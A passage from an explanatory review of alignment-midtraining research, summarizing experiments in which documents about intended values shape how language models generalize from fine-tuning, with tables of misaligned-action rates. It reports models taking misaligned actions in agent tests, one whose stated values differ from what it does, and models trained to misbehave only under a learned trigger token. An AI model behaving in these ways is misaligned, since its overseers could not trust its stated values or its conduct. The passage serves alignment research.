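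Their other experiments suggest that reasons matter. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the test reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Training on replies that also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to 3%. They then tried conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These looked much less like the test, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and led to better results on a broader audit of misaligned behavior.

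Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) reported a similar benefit from documents that explain a specification of the model's intended behavior. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the models that Chloe Li's team released and found nearly the same results. The table shows the rate of misaligned actions in agent tests, in percent.

| Training | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, remeasured | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, remeasured |
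|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 54 | 51 | 68 | 67 |
| Alignment fine-tuning alone | 14 | 14 | 48 | 48 |
| Documents, then alignment fine-tuning | 7 | 11 | 5 | 3 |

On Qwen2.5, documents turned a modest improvement into a near-complete one. On Qwen3, alignment fine-tuning alone had already done most of the work.

### The stress test

Baines and colleagues then tested alignment midtraining in a setting where they could control which motives the data supported. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which ranks the qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year, or it can choose the cheapest crew. They wrote one set of midtraining documents about clerks who follow the charter and another about clerks who maximize profit.

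They used three main models, with 12, 27 and about 110 billion parameters, and between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of midtraining. They mixed the synthetic documents one to one with replayed pretraining data. Each model then received general instruction training and 8,192 examples of the task. In the ambiguous version of these examples, following the charter and pursuing profit always led to the same choice of crew, but in the test they led to different choices.

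The table shows how often the largest model followed the motive from its documents after 190 million tokens of midtraining, in percent.

| Motive in the documents | All task examples ambiguous | 2% of task examples contradict the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90 | 13 |
| Maximize profit | 92 | 46 |

The first column shows a strong effect from midtraining. The same fine-tuning examples produced nearly opposite behavior, depending on the documents used in midtraining. But replacing 164 of those examples undid this effect. The paper gives the size of the contradicting text as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, and both are tiny compared with the midtraining data.

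Arithmetic like that in the flatterer example makes this less surprising. If the odds start at 9 to 1 for the charter, and a contradicting example has a 1% chance under the charter and a 99% chance under the profit motive, one such example changes the odds to 0.09 to 0.99. The charter's probability falls from 90% to about 8%. After the replacement, the profit motive also fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter fails on 164. Training rewards better fit, which favors the profit motive. Fine-tuning doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the arithmetic explains how a few clear examples can outweigh a large number of documents.

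A fairer test of competing evidence uses a mixture of examples that favors neither motive overall. Baines and colleagues tried one with 80% ambiguous examples, 10% that favored the charter and 10% that favored profit. Both instilled motives still weakened.

The contradicting examples also made the model more sensitive to price. When trained only on ambiguous examples, the model kept choosing the charter's crew even as its price rose relative to the cheapest one. When contradicting examples replaced 2% of these, the model chose that crew less and less as the price rose. Yet both models could discuss the charter about equally well and claimed to prefer rules over profit about equally often, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference.

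### Rules that fine-tuning never shows

Alignment midtraining is most valuable if it can teach behavior that developers cannot demonstrate. To test whether it can, Baines and colleagues used documents that described all seven of the charter's deciding rules, but task examples that covered only five, always following the charter. The largest model followed the two rules missing from the examples 53% of the time after training on documents about the charter, compared with 19% after unrelated documents. The 27-billion-parameter model improved only from 26% to 37%.

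Part of that gain came from worked cases in the documents. The gain shrank in both models when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that showed clerks applying the two missing rules with an equal amount of general description. This may help explain why Kutasov and colleagues' stories work, since they also show behavior together with its reasons. The finding is less encouraging for situations that nobody can foresee well enough to write a story about.

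A second setting gave worse results. The team invented a dialect of Python and trained models on documents about its rules, then on correct programs that used four of the rules and omitted four others. As the programs taught the first four, use of the omitted rules fell from 75% to 50% in the largest model and from 48% to 9% in the smallest. Because the programs never used the omitted rules, they may have taught the models that those rules were unnecessary.

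### Supervised examples against rewards

The post-training method also matters. Baines and colleagues added the weight changes from midtraining to a public chat model with 26 billion parameters, then trained it on the ambiguous voyages using either supervised examples or reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With supervised examples, documents about the charter raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34% over the control. With reinforcement learning, the difference was only 8%, and both models chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time.

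When the model could reason first, it often discussed ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, but still picked the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues cannot tell whether it had lost some of the rules or had retained them without following them. The shift toward profit may come from earlier pretraining, since ordinary text often describes businesses choosing the lowest bid. If so, midtraining had suppressed this tendency without removing it, and reinforcement learning brought it out.

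This fits OpenAI's finding that the effects of documents fade during reasoning training, but not Kutasov and colleagues' finding that they persist. The studies differ in their documents, models, amount of text and rewards. The rewards are a plausible reason for the disagreement, because rewards for harmless behavior reinforce what the documents teach, while rewards on an ambiguous task can reinforce a different motive. However, no experiment has varied the rewards while holding the rest fixed.

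Reinforcement learning can also make good behavior generalize to new cases without special documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and that these improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

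### How much do the documents add?

Baines and colleagues also reran another of Chloe Li's experiments on six models. The midtraining documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to American values, and the later fine-tuning taught only the liking for cream cheese. If midtraining shapes how a model generalizes from fine-tuning, documents and fine-tuning together should change the broader value by more than the sum of their separate effects. For a score T on that value, the extra effect is

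T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose 20% of a model's answers favor American values with neither the documents nor the fine-tuning, 40% with only the documents, 25% with only the fine-tuning and 60% with both. The extra effect of combining them is 60 − 40 − 25 + 20 = 15 points. Of the twelve results, six were clearly above zero, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest were about 20 points for affordability in one model and 16 points for American values in another, and neither model showed a clear effect on the other value. Each run used one random seed, so the results show that the effect is inconsistent but not which models benefit.

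Examples that contradicted the specification did less relative damage in the agent tests on Qwen2.5 than in the voyage task. With alignment examples only, the rate of misaligned actions was 6% with documents and 44% without them. When 2% of the examples contradicted the specification, the rates were 31% and 65%. The documents' advantage shrank only from 38 points to 34, though both models got much worse. At 20% contradicting examples, the model with documents reached 67%, as bad as the original chat model. Chloe Li's team had reported a flatter curve, but it began near 50% with no contradicting examples, which conflicts with the 5% reported elsewhere in the same paper.

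Baines and colleagues accept that midtraining improves a well-specified training pipeline, but they object to relying on it where the pipeline has gaps or mistakes. Most of their conditions used a single random seed, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones that the researchers copied.

### Persistence and confinement

Unrelated training can also remove the effect without contradicting it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI to compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of ordinary instruction training. The documents contained about 5.1 million tokens and the trained answers only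 0.19 million, so the 37-point gap is weak evidence about the format of the data. The loss of the advantage is still evidence that unrelated training can remove the effect.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used midtraining to confine bad behavior rather than prevent it. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a special research mode named by that token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in this mode, and tested it without the token. The rate of risky advice was 21%, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompt but was not trained on the documents. Misalignment on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. Harmless traits in the same data, such as answering in German, still appeared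 without the token.

This is direct evidence that changing the starting point can affect which lessons generalize. However, ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, was a better defense, leaving less risky advice and about as little broad misalignment. The results did not hold reliably for models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the fine-tuning data brought back some of the misbehavior even without the token.
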